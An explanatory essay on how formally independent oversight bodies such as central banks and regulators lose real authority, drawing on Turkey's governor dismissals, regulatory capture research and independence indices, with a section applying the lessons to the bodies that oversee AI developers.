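# When formally independent oversight bodies lose real power over the organizations they oversee

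## What does it mean for an overseer to be independent only on paper?

An oversight body, or overseer, has the job of checking an organization and can, at least on paper, constrain it. Examples include banking supervisors, drug regulators and the audit committees of company boards. Central banks also count, because they can refuse to set the low interest rates that governments tend to want. Lawmakers and founders often make such bodies independent by giving the head a fixed term or the body its own budget, so that people who dislike a decision cannot simply reverse it. Sometimes this works, but in other cases the legal text stays the same for years while the overseer loses the ability to say no.

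Turkey's central bank is a clear case. A 2001 amendment let the bank choose its own monetary policy, with stable prices as the main goal, and the Central Bank of the Republic of Türkiye's *Part 1 General Information*, a chapter of its annual report for 2025, still describes its powers that way. In September 2018 the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, used those powers to raise interest rates by 6.25 percentage points to stop a currency crisis. The bank held rates at 24% into 2019, which helped push the economy into recession. On July 6, 2019, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed Çetinkaya a year before his four-year term ended. According to BusinessLIVE's *Recep Erdogan orders Turkey's central bank to help ailing economy* (2019), Erdoğan then told an audience in Ankara that the governor had not been following instructions on interest rates.

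Under the central bank law, a governor could lose the post only for breaking specific prohibitions, such as the ban on holding shares in banks, or for lasting incapacity, as Cem Tecimer explained in Verfassungsblog's *“Is the Turkish Central Bank Independent?” as an Uninteresting Question* (2020). The government relied instead on two decrees, one that allowed it to remove senior officials for poor performance and one that let the president remove them at will. Tecimer thought the at-will decree was plainly void because a presidential decree ranks below a statute. He found the performance decree a harder question because it had the force of law. Durmuş Yılmaz, a former governor, also objected that the law did not permit the dismissal, the news site bianet reported. Çetinkaya did not get the post back, and the new governor, Murat Uysal, announced that the bank would continue to use its tools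 independently.

Erdoğan dismissed Uysal in November 2020. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, lasted four months and lost the job shortly after the bank sharply raised its main rate, according to DW's *Turkey* (2021). In June 2024 the Constitutional Court published a ruling that annulled the president's authority, under a 2018 decree-law, to fire governors early. By then Erdoğan had fired five governors in five years, according to Business Recorder, and annual inflation was 75%. But the ruling gave parliament a year to write a new law, and the justice minister insisted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Top court's ruling won't affect presidential powers, says minister* that the president's constitutional power over senior appointments was unchanged.

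### Formal independence, actual independence and real authority

Formal independence is the independence that a statute, charter or contract gives an overseer. Actual independence is the degree to which the overseer decides without direction from those who appoint it, pay it or are overseen by it. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) splits actual independence into two parts. A regulator has to form its own view of what it wants, and it has to be able to act on that view. Çetinkaya formed his own view but lost the ability to act on it.

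A government can also get its way without firing anybody. *Erosion of Central Bank independence in Turkey* (Demiralp Yılankaya and Demiralp Cuda, 2019) found that in the decade before these dismissals, the bank was already giving in to growing government pressure, although the law guaranteed its right to choose its own policy tools. Giving in to pressure is harder to see than a dismissal, and probably more common.

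Formal and actual independence also don't reliably go together. When Maggetti scored 16 European regulators on both, formal independence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's was less so. Sixteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate link, but they do show that actual independence can't be reliably inferred from a statute.

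Real authority is effective control over a decision, whoever holds the legal right to make it. After July 2019, Turkey's central bank kept the legal right to set interest rates, but much of the real authority, though not all, moved to the presidential palace. Observers had expected Uysal to be a more obedient governor than Çetinkaya, yet Erdoğan fired him too. Tecimer guesses that a loyal governor is not enough to make an established bank with its own precedents and habits comply. If so, the staff hold some of the real authority, and a president has more trouble taking it from them.

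### Losing power upward and downward

In Turkey the central bank lost power to the politician who appointed its governor. An overseer can also lose power to the organization it is supposed to check. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks, supervised Washington Mutual until the bank collapsed in September 2008. From 2004 to 2008 its examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the office took no public enforcement action against the bank in those years, even when the bank failed to fix major problems. It accepted management's assurances instead. It also resisted a second regulator's attempts to step in, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. Nobody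 needed to overrule the office, because it knew about the problems and did not use its legal power to act on them.

An examiner who goes easy on a bank may be deferring to the bank or to a superior who wants banks treated leniently, and it can be difficult to tell which. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision and concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to get them fixed. This resembles the Washington Mutual case. But the review also blamed decisions made above the examiners. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) describes these decisions. The Federal Reserve had loosened its rules in response to a law Congress passed in 2018, and a shift in supervisory policy had encouraged a less assertive approach.

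Research has mostly followed the same division. Work on central banks focuses on their independence from governments, measured by signs such as the legal terms of appointment or how often governors change. Work on capture focuses on the influence of regulated industries.

### Capture

Capture happens when an industry steadily shifts its overseer's decisions toward the industry's own interests. The classic source is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the regulation operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

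The argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry can use that power by asking for money, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler thought that cash is usually the least attractive, because new firms would enter the industry to share it. This explains why the United States had oil import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, when a subsidy of $2.5 billion would have pleased the industry just as much. Refiners would have had to split a subsidy with newcomers.

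A small group can get its way in a democracy partly because voters decide rarely, at the same time, and on all issues together. If a policy costs each voter a few dollars, learning about it isn't worth the effort. The same policy is worth a great deal to the industry, so the industry pays for campaigns, organizes votes and works against legislators who refuse. A politician cannot build a lasting majority from people who are each slightly annoyed by a different subsidy.

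Stigler tested this on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. If the theory holds, limits should be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railroad hauls were long, since trucks competed mainly on short hauls. Both predictions held, and states with better roads also had looser limits. Together the three factors accounted for half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weak results, as Stigler admitted.

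In Stigler's account, an industry buys legislation from a political party rather than from the regulator. Its influence can therefore reach an overseer through the people who appoint it and write its mandate. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that an agency with little independence from politicians should have a lot from the industry, because it cannot serve two masters. That holds when politicians and the industry want different things, but once the industry has won over the politicians, an agency that obeys them also serves the industry. Stigler therefore thought it was useless to lecture the members of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroad regulator that many economists accused of favoring railroads. He argued that only a change in their political support and in what earned them rewards would produce a different commission.

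Stigler's theory has been very influential, but the evidence for it is thinner than its reputation suggests. A reassessment in ProMarket fifty years later lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The more damaging criticism is about method. Stigler wanted to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it, but every regulation benefits somebody, so a search for winners always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask anyone alleging capture to state what the public interest was, in a form that could turn out to be wrong. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry, and that the industry intended the shift and did something that plausibly caused it. By that standard, 500 deficiencies and no enforcement action are strong evidence that the Office of Thrift Supervision failed the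 public, but they don't establish capture, because an agency can also be timid, badly led or wrong about the risk.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regulator, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. Weak capture is a reason to repair a regulator rather than abolish it, though people who find evidence of industry influence often jump to abolition.

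### Four routes, and the overseers of AI

An overseer can lose real authority in four main ways. The people who appoint its head can dismiss that person or signal that they might. Its funders can cut its money or attach conditions. The organization it oversees, or that organization's staff or investors, can threaten to move beyond its reach. And the organization can control what the overseer knows, until the overseer is approving decisions it cannot judge.

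All four matter for the companies that train the most capable AI models, called developers here. Some of the bodies that oversee developers sit inside the companies. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee made up of directors, and Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members choose part of its board. Governments run testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises developers under EU law. The state attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, which gave them a say when OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit, restructured in 2025. Private evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, test models by arrangement with developers.

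Some of these bodies barely count as overseers, because they can be free to form their own opinions but have almost no power to enforce them. The British and American institutes began by testing models under voluntary agreements, with no legal power to demand a model or block its release. A private evaluator can publish what it finds, but it depends on the developer for access.

The lesson from central banks that carries over best is that a rule against dismissal is worth little if the appointing power can find another legal way to remove an overseer and no court steps in quickly. Other parts of the comparison carry over badly. A central bank can set interest rates without anyone's cooperation, while an AI overseer needs the developer to give it access. The inflation rate is also public, so people could see the results when Turkey held interest rates too low. *Unorthodox Monetary Policy Leads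 to Rising Inflation and a Depreciating Currency*, by Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee, traces them in the exchange rate, in prices and even in higher long-term interest rates. There is no monthly figure for how safe an AI model is, so an AI overseer could yield to pressure for years before outsiders noticed.

The argument about concentrated interests in capture research should apply especially strongly to AI. There are few leading developers, and Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into lobbying. The public's stake, a possible accident, is spread over everybody and easy to ignore. Stigler's predicted result transfers less well, because the regulators he described, such as those in trucking, kept newcomers out and prices up. With AI, the more obvious fear is a lax overseer like the Office of Thrift Supervision, although a licensing scheme that only the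 largest developers could satisfy would fit Stigler's pattern.

For oversight bodies inside companies, the two sources of pressure are the same. The company that the committee or trust is checking also set it up, funds it and supplies most of its information. A government regulator under pressure from industry can at least hope for support from politicians, and one under pressure from politicians can hope for support from industry. An internal body has no such alternative unless a court or an attorney general takes an interest.

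### The case against independence

More independence does not always make an overseer better. Gilardi and Maggetti note that the spread of independent regulators leaves more and more of life to institutions that voters do not elect and elected officials do not directly control. An overseer that cannot be removed can also be wrong for a long time. Nor does independence guarantee competence. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent by law and in practice, with more than 2,500 staff and strong powers, but critics still blamed its light-touch regulation for failing to prevent the financial crisis, and the government then broke it up.

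Erdoğan's complaint can be defended. The economy had shrunk by 2.6% in the first quarter of 2019, voters would hold the president responsible, and the governor had reorganized the bank and cut the number of rate-setting meetings without asking. It is also fair to question why an unelected official should decide how deep a recession goes. The usual reply is that short-term pressure leads to bad monetary policy. Turkey's later inflation supports that reply, but only in hindsight and for one country. A rule that protects good governors would also protect an incompetent one.

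On paper, Turkish law had a reasonable way to hold the central bank answerable for results without letting the government direct its individual decisions. The government and the bank jointly set inflation targets for three years at a time, and the bank alone chooses how to reach them, according to the Central Bank of the Republic of Türkiye's *FAQ*. If it misses a target, it must explain why, both publicly and in writing to the government. This arrangement depends on a goal precise enough that a miss is obvious. Most regulators do not have one; Gilardi and Maggetti describe their goals as mixed, broad and unclear compared with those of central banks. An AI overseer's performance is harder still to judge, because its successes are accidents that did not happen, and a cautious overseer and an obstructive one may produce the same record. That makes it harder to justify giving such a body complete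 protection, and gives a government or developer that wants to be rid of it an easy pretext.

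## How is the gap between legal and actual independence measured?

Economists have done most of the measuring, mostly on central banks. They score a bank's statute and how the government treats the bank in practice, then compare the two scores. Both depend on scoring choices that can change the result.

### Scoring the law

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, built the legal index that most later researchers have used or adapted. They read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries for each decade from 1950 to 1989 and answered the same 16 questions about every law. Four questions are about the governor: how long the term lasts, who appoints the governor, who can dismiss the governor and on what grounds, and whether the governor may hold another government post. Three are about policy formulation, including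 who has the final word when the bank and the government disagree. One is about how much priority the law gives to stable prices. The other eight are about limits on lending to the government, which matter because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with newly created money, which pushes up prices.

Each possible answer has a fixed score from 0, for no independence, to 1. A governor's term of more than eight years scores 1.00, and a four-year term scores 0.25. A law that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83, and one that lets the executive dismiss the governor unconditionally scores 0. The coders considered only the text of the law because they wanted to measure how governments applied it separately.

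They then combined the 16 scores into one number. They averaged the four scores for the governor and gave the result a weight of 0.20. Policy formulation got a weight of 0.15, and the question about the final word made up half of that group. Objectives got 0.15, and limits on lending got the remaining 0.50. Argentina's law in the 1980s comes out like this:

| Group | What the law provided | Score | Weight | Contribution |
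|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Four-year term (0.25); the cabinet appoints (0.25); dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83); no other government post (1.00) | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.117 |
| Policy formulation | The bank only advises on monetary policy (0.33); the executive always has the final word (0.00); no role in the budget (0.00) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.012 |
| Objectives | Stable prices, alongside goals that may conflict with them (0.40) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
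| Limits on lending | Loose limits on loans (0.33); only the central government may borrow (1.00); six other provisions | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.211 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | 0.40 |

By this measure, Argentina's central bank was slightly more independent than the median, which was about 0.33. Turkey scored 0.46, close to the United States at 0.48. But Argentina's governors lasted about a year each, although the law gave them four. A coder who reads only the statute would miss the tradition, followed by every governor, of offering to resign whenever the government or even just the finance minister changed.

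The researchers chose the weights by judging what was plausible. Equal weights gave very similar results overall, but the choice can still affect a particular bank's score. A law with full marks on lending and none on anything else would score 0.50, more than the United States.

### What the later indices changed

*A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (Adrian, Khan and Menand 2024), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), criticizes those weights and the way the index gives partial credit. Suppose a bank's own board picks the governor for ten years and the law bars the governor from other government posts, but the government can dismiss the governor at any time for no reason. The 1992 scheme awards 0.15 of the 0.20 points available for the governor, even though a ten-year term gives little protection if the government can end it at any time.

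Their index instead has ten yes-or-no questions, some of them demanding. A governor counts as independent only if the term outlasts the electoral cycle, somebody outside the executive has a say in the appointment, the government can dismiss the governor only for cause and not over policy, the job is paid, and the governor cannot hold another high executive post. If any of these conditions is missing, the score is 0. Of the 151 monetary authorities they scored, 25% had an independent governor and 17% had an independent governing body, but 58% could set monetary policy without the executive. So at least a third of them can legally set policy alone while their governor lacks full legal protection. Çetinkaya was in roughly this position in 2019.

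To set the weights, Adrian and colleagues asked senior officials at 193 monetary authorities to rate the importance of each feature from 0 to 5. Of the 87 who answered, 20 were governors and 37 were general counsels or heads of legal departments. They know the subject well but have a stake in the answer. Officials in Europe and in rich countries were also much more likely to reply. More respondents rated financial independence as critical than any other feature. It includes the bank's control over how much of its profit goes to the government, and the 1992 index left it out entirely. The survey may not have changed the scores much, because the average ratings for the ten features run only from about 4.1 to 4.7, so the weighted score should be close to a simple count of the yes answers.

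*The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* (Romelli, 2022) adds criteria on the bank's finances and its duty to report, for a total of 42 in six groups. Its index covers 154 countries from 1972 to 2017 and dates every legal change, so researchers can study what came before and after a reform. The six groups have equal weight, so reporting and disclosure count as much as control over monetary policy. Adrian and colleagues doubt that reporting duties belong in the index. The US Congress imposed them on the Federal Reserve in the late 1970s to put more pressure on it, so a criterion that rewards them may raise a bank's score when its independence has fallen.

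*Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) keeps the 1992 questions and weights but extends coverage to 192 countries between 1970 and 2023. Countries missing from the older datasets tend to be more authoritarian and to have less independent central banks, so earlier work probably overstated how independent the world's central banks are. Including them can change other findings too. In the full sample, greater legal independence is associated with lower unemployment, but the same scores have no significant link to unemployment in two of the three smaller samples that older datasets cover.

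These datasets also give somewhat different impressions of recent trends. Romelli counted 35 legal changes after 2016 that increased independence and only 7 that reduced it, while Garriga emphasizes the many reductions, as the Frankfurt research institute IMFS (2026) noted. But the shares of reductions are closer than that emphasis suggests, at about a quarter in Garriga (42 of 174 reforms since 2000 lowered a bank's independence score) and one in six in Romelli, over a shorter period. For the question of dismissal, the more useful finding is that reforms since 2000 have mostly strengthened parts of the law other than the governor's own protection.

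### An index for regulators

*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) adapted the method to 106 regulators in 17 West European countries, across seven sectors: telecommunications, electricity, financial markets, competition, pharmaceuticals, food safety and the environment. Questions about price stability and lending limits don't apply to a food safety agency, so Gilardi used five equally weighted groups of questions, on the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relationship with government and parliament, its control over its money and staff, and how far it shares its regulatory powers with others. One question asks whether any body other than a court can overturn the agency's decisions. Officials at the agencies filled in questionnaires about the written rules.

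The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. About a fifth of the regulators scored 0, because in those cases a ministry did the regulating itself. Regulators of telecommunications and electricity scored about twice as high on average as those for medicines, food and the environment.

Gilardi's scoring rules give an agency 1.00 for the source of its budget if it is funded entirely by fees from the industry it regulates, and 0 if it depends on government money. This makes sense for Gilardi's purpose, which was to measure independence from politicians. But the score would be misleading as a measure of independence in general, because an agency funded by the firms it regulates may become dependent on them.

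### Turnover

The most common measure of actual independence is the turnover rate, which is the number of times an oversight body changes its head divided by the number of years. Iceland changed its central bank governor once in 29 years, a rate of 0.03. Argentina's rate from 1950 to 1989 was 0.93, which means its governors stayed about 13 months on average. Turkey changed governors five times in the five years from July 2019, a rate of 1.0, the same as Argentina's in the 1980s.

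Cukierman and colleagues put the threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.25 changes of central bank governor a year, and treated a higher rate as a sign of dependence. At the threshold, the average governor stays four to five years. Electoral cycles last at least four years in most countries, so above the threshold governors tend to leave sooner than the governments they deal with. Politicians then get frequent chances to pick somebody who will do what they want, and a governor has little reason to start anything that would run past the next election. The legal term of office explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover.

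The threshold comes from this reasoning about elections, and the data support it only loosely. Turnover of 0.25 or more was clearly associated with inflation. Below that, the association was barely significant, although the estimated effect was not much smaller. The threshold does at least pick out unusual banks. The trade publication Central Banking's *Median bank has had four governors in past 20 years* reports that most of the 28 central banks in a 2022 survey had three, four or five governors over two decades. Four governors means three changes, or 0.15 a year, and five means 0.20. For a new body, such as the US government's AI testing center, the rate means very little, because a single departure in the first two years already makes it 0.5.

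Low turnover is harder to interpret than high turnover because it can occur whether a governor is compliant or independent, a limitation Cukierman and colleagues acknowledge. A governor who never refuses anything gives the government no reason to replace them. Iceland had the lowest turnover of the industrial countries and also the highest inflation, and Turkey's central bank was giving in to government pressure before Erdoğan fired anybody. But a governor who outlasts several governments and keeps prices stable can build a reputation that makes governments hesitate to interfere.

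They also sent a questionnaire to monetary policy specialists and got usable answers for 23 countries. Some questions covered the same topics as the legal index but asked about practice, such as how tight the limits on lending were. Others had no counterpart in the statutes. The most informative question for measuring the gap asked whether conflicts between the bank and the government had ever clearly ended in the bank's favor.

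Some countries ranked very differently on the questionnaire than on the legal index. Among the 23, Italy ranked joint 18th on the legal index and joint fifth on the questionnaire, while Peru fell from joint seventh to 21st. The questionnaire comes closest to measuring the gap directly, but it relies on the opinions of a small, nonrandom group of experts and covers only the 1980s. Other researchers have used appointees' political ties as evidence of actual independence.

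There are far fewer measures of actual independence for regulators. In 2005 Gilardi wrote that the field still needed comparable indicators of informal independence, and raised the possibility that formal independence is partly a ceremony that makes a government's decisions look legitimate. Maggetti tried to provide such indicators by scoring the informal independence of 16 European regulators.

### What it takes to prove capture

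Legal scores and turnover rates concern an overseer's relations with politicians. Showing that an industry has swayed an overseer's decisions in its favor takes different evidence. Carpenter and Moss's test requires three things that are hard to supply: a refutable standard of the public interest, a shift of policy away from that standard and toward the industry, and proof that the industry wanted the shift and helped to cause it.

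The standard "Banks should be safe" is too vague. "Banks should hold enough capital to survive a 20% fall in house prices" is better, because economists can argue about whether the benefits justify the cost and might conclude that they do not. The accuser also needs to choose the standard without considering who gained from the policy.

To show a shift, researchers need a comparison, for example with the agency's earlier decisions or those of a similar agency, because a rule that was lax from the beginning may simply be a bad rule.

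The industry's efforts must explain a good part of what happened. Showing that firms lobbied and the policy later changed isn't enough, since the agency might have changed its mind anyway.

The Office of Thrift Supervision is a good test case. The standard is fairly easy to state, because nobody thinks examiners should keep finding serious problems at a bank and never take public action against it. The shift is harder to show. The Senate's figures cover 2004 to 2008, so anyone alleging capture would need to find out whether the office had been tougher on similar banks before, or whether another regulator was tougher at the time. The industry's role is the hardest to show. Letters in which the bank asked for leniency and got it would help, as would a credible threat to switch regulators. If the office's leaders sincerely believed banks could manage their own risks, that would count against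 capture, unless the industry had worked to persuade them of it.

The test is so strict that an accuser can fail it even when capture happened. Firms rarely write down that they intend to weaken a regulator, and an official who hopes for a job in the industry may never mention it. A failed accusation therefore does not prove that an overseer is sound. For AI overseers, the test is hard to apply even before the question of intent arises, because there is no agreement on how much risk from a new model the public should accept. Without such a standard, it is difficult to say that a decision departed from it.

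### Where the measurements go wrong

Coders disagree even when they apply the same scheme to the same kind of law. Garriga compared the new scores with other researchers' versions of the 1992 index and found a correlation of 0.91 with the original scores, 0.88 with a dataset by the political scientists Bodea and Hicks, and 0.75 with Romelli's. At 0.75, two sets of scores share only a little over half of their variation. Garriga attributes most of the differences to reforms that one team found and another missed, different dates for the same reform, and different readings of some provisions. *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, Eijffinger and de Haan's new survey of the field, also finds "striking differences" between indices for some central banks, although most of the indices descend from the 1992 one.

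Indexes of legal independence differ in how they score a statute that has no provision for dismissing the head of an oversight body. The 1992 index awards 1.00, as if dismissal were impossible. Gilardi's index awards 0.33 and reserves 1.00 for laws under which dismissal is impossible. How well such a statute protects an official from being fired depends on how the country's courts treat the missing provision.

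Coders also have to decide which legal texts to score. On the day Erdoğan removed Çetinkaya, Turkey's central bank law alone would have scored 0.83 for dismissal, but the decree that let the president remove senior officials at will would have scored 0.

Even a perfect reading of the law would not reveal where people ignore it. In the 1992 data, legal scores and turnover rates had practically no correlation among either industrial or developing countries. Central banks' descriptions of their own statutes can also be unreliable. When Adrian and colleagues checked an IMF survey against the legislation, they found several central banks that reported price stability as their primary objective although the law did not appear to say so.

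The turnover rate has a different weakness because it counts all departures alike. A governor who retires on schedule adds as much to it as one the president fires over interest rates. The rate also covers only the governor, as Romelli points out, so a government could replace the rest of the board without affecting it.

Researchers also often check turnover against inflation, on the theory that dependent banks let prices rise, but high inflation can itself lead to a governor's removal. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007) followed governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that a governor was more likely to be replaced in a given year when inflation was higher. It concluded that turnover is a poor indicator of independence. Cukierman and colleagues had already found that high inflation in one decade predicted more turnover in the next. But they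 also found that high turnover predicted later inflation, so they thought that each increases the other and kept the measure. Their view seems reasonable for extreme cases like Argentina. In milder cases, a government that replaces a governor for failing to control inflation may just be holding the bank to its job.

Japan is the hardest case for all of these measures. In the 1980s, the Bank of Japan scored 0.18 on the legal index, one of the lowest among industrial countries, and its turnover rate was 0.30, above the threshold. Both figures suggest a dependent bank, but inflation averaged 3%, the same as in West Germany, whose central bank had the highest legal score of all.

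*The Myth of Central Bank Independence*, from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, attributes Japan's stable prices to a Bank of Japan that, before 1998, was far more independent in practice than its law implied. It also argues that the Federal Reserve is less independent than its law implies. Cukierman and colleagues instead think that the Bank of Japan was subordinate, but to a Ministry of Finance that disliked inflation unusually strongly. Both accounts predict stable prices, so inflation figures cannot decide between them, but a record of when the bank and the ministry disagreed, and of who got their way, could.

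The Mercatus Center concludes that researchers should stop trying to measure independence and that policymakers should focus on transparency and accountability. Its criticism of legal scores is fair, but its argument about Japan is a claim about how independent the bank was in practice, and checking that claim requires some measure of the bank's independence in practice.

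## Do stronger legal guarantees make overseers more independent in practice?

Stronger legal guarantees seem to help somewhat, but less than lawmakers usually hope. In Western Europe, the heads of regulators survive changes of government more often when the law gives their agencies more independence. But governments also tend to fill these jobs with political allies, and stronger legal guarantees for central banks have not led to more independent governors.

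### How long regulators' heads last

Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?* (2012) provides the best evidence that the law matters. They collected data on 321 chief executives of 87 regulators in 17 West European countries, in the seven sectors that Gilardi had scored, and inferred each agency's actual independence from when its heads left. They combined the turnover rate with political vulnerability, which they define as the share of changes of government followed by a change of chief executive within six months.

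When the head of an oversight body leaves soon after a new government takes office, the government can choose a successor, whether the head was forced out, stepped aside or reached the end of a term. After the Greek election of March 2004, for example, the new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator. Open dismissals like this are rare. Many heads resign under pressure, and even more are not reappointed, which a rule against dismissal does not prevent. Portugal's government declined to reappoint Abel Mateus, the chairman of the competition authority, after he had argued with ministers over his tough measures against former state-owned utilities.

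To measure formal independence, Hanretty and Koop used Gilardi's data on the statutes but estimated statistically how much each question should count. They then adjusted for other differences between countries. The two that mattered most were the rule of law (how far people and governments obey laws and courts) and the number of veto players (parties or institutions whose consent a government needs before it can act).

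After these adjustments, an agency with formal independence one standard deviation higher scored about 0.2 higher on actual independence, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Hanretty and Koop call this effect modest. The rule of law had an effect more than twice as large. They calculated that for Greece's financial markets regulator to become as independent as Germany's, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and give the regulator the third-highest formal independence in the sample.

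Even this modest effect is fragile. Before any adjustment, the correlation between formal and actual independence was almost zero (0.03). The link appears only after controlling for the rule of law and the other differences, probably because countries with a weaker rule of law had often written stronger statutes. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government, the effect narrowly missed even the loosest usual threshold for statistical significance.

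The two measures also overlap somewhat. Five of the 22 questions about the statutes concern the length, renewal or ending of the head's term, and a law that sets longer terms will lower turnover even if politicians have as much influence as before. Hanretty and Koop think there are too few such questions to explain the result.

They also considered whether long-serving heads are just obedient. Only 26 had served twelve years or more, and 18 of those ran agencies where no change of government had led to a quick change of head. The biographies of the other eight did not suggest obedience either. Gordon Borrie, who ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for 16 years, mostly under Conservative governments, later entered the House of Lords as a Labour peer. This check is reassuring about the longest-serving heads, but it doesn't cover the rest.

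### Who gets the job

According to scilog's *Between party politics and independence*, the political scientist Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied appointments to about 700 top posts at some 100 regulators between 1996 and 2013. He found that governments had responded to their loss of control over these agencies by choosing more people with party ties to run them. In *Between politicization and independence*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2015) explains that formal independence makes an agency harder to politicize but also gives a government more reason to put someone like-minded in charge.

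Both findings can be true of the same kind of agency in the same part of the world. Suppose a government appoints a party loyalist to a protected six-year term, and the loyalist stays through the next change of government. Turnover and vulnerability will both be low, so Hanretty and Koop's method will count the agency as independent. It is independent of the new government, which is stuck with a regulator it did not choose, but the old government had a friendly regulator for as long as it stayed in power.

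The pattern is similar for central banks. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, examined 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020 and asked three questions about each:

- Did the new governor have ties to the government, through a job there just before the appointment, a shared ideology or family?
- Did the international press describe the appointment as politically motivated?
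- Did academic economists from the country consider the governor politically independent at the time? (The researchers wrote to 587 economists and got 262 responses.)

A governor's score is the share of the three answers that point to independence. The average was 0.55. About 45% of the governors shared the ruling party's ideology, 27% came straight from a government job and 3% had family ties. A stricter version counts a governor as independent only if no answer points to a lack of independence, and 32% met that standard.

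These scores seem to reflect real differences in independence. Governors who scored one standard deviation higher were about 32% less likely to leave early, and economists looking back judged them to have acted more independently. But ties to one government don't make a governor obedient to the next. Yannis Stournaras moved from finance minister to governor of Greece's central bank in 2014, which counts as a tie. Prosecutors later charged his wife, and many people saw the case as an attempt to make him resign. The courts eventually cleared her.

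Legal independence rose considerably from the late 1990s, while the average independence score of new governors stayed roughly flat. Ioannidou and colleagues compared appointments within the same country and found no relation between the strength of the law and the governor's independence, even for the provisions on governors' appointment, terms and dismissal. The result held for rich and poor countries, for each of the three questions separately, and when they excluded the euro area.

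Once a central bank had gained the power to set its own policy, stronger legal protection for governors was associated with less independent appointees. A rise of 0.1 in the protection score, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a governor's independence score about 0.19 lower, or half a standard deviation, than the same rise would have predicted before the bank had that power. Ioannidou and colleagues favor the explanation that politicians who can no longer set interest rates or easily remove the governor care more about who the governor is. The tendency was weaker in countries that were trying to join the European Union or receiving an IMF loan, where outsiders were watching.

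The lack of any overall relation between legal guarantees and governors' independence is better supported than the claim that appointments became "increasingly politically motivated" after reforms, though that claim is plausible. The claim depends on comparing appointments before and after a reform within each country, and the 274 fully scored governors amount to fewer than five per country. The estimated slope is also so steep that it can hold only for small changes, since the governor's score runs only from 0 to 1. Countries usually made other changes when they gave their banks power over policy, such as limiting lending to the government, so it is hard to say which change governments were reacting to.

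Inflation was about 24% lower under governors who scored one standard deviation higher on independence (for example, 7.6% instead of 10%), and sovereign debt crises were rarer. Ioannidou and colleagues warn that the causation may run the other way, with governments in financial trouble appointing allies. In a 2024 draft, they also linked independent governors to fewer currency crises, but that result did not survive into the 2025 version.

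Where the central bank had an explicit inflation target, the governor's personal independence made no visible difference to inflation. Overseers without a comparably clear target, including those that check AI developers, probably depend more on who runs them.

### When politicians find another route

A government that can no longer give the central bank orders may appoint an ally to it instead. Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, call this kind of substitution the seesaw effect. They argue that bad policies usually persist because someone powerful benefits from them, so a reform that blocks one way of delivering the benefit leaves the demand for it in place.

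In their model, a lobby pays a politician to adopt a harmful policy, such as cheap credit that causes inflation. The politician puts weight λ on the welfare of citizens and 1 − λ on the lobby's payments, and λ is higher where elections, courts and parliaments constrain politicians more. A reform, such as a law that makes the central bank independent, adds a penalty ρ for each unit of the harmful policy. The lobby then buys this amount of it:

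π = (1/β) × [α − (λη + ρ) / (1 − λ)]

If the result is negative, the lobby buys nothing. Here α is the value of the policy to the lobby, η is the harm to citizens, and β determines how quickly the lobby's benefit tapers off. Setting α, β and η to 1 and the penalty to 0.2 gives these amounts:

| Limits on politicians | λ | Harmful policy before the reform | After the reform | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
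| Weak | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Middling | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Strong | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

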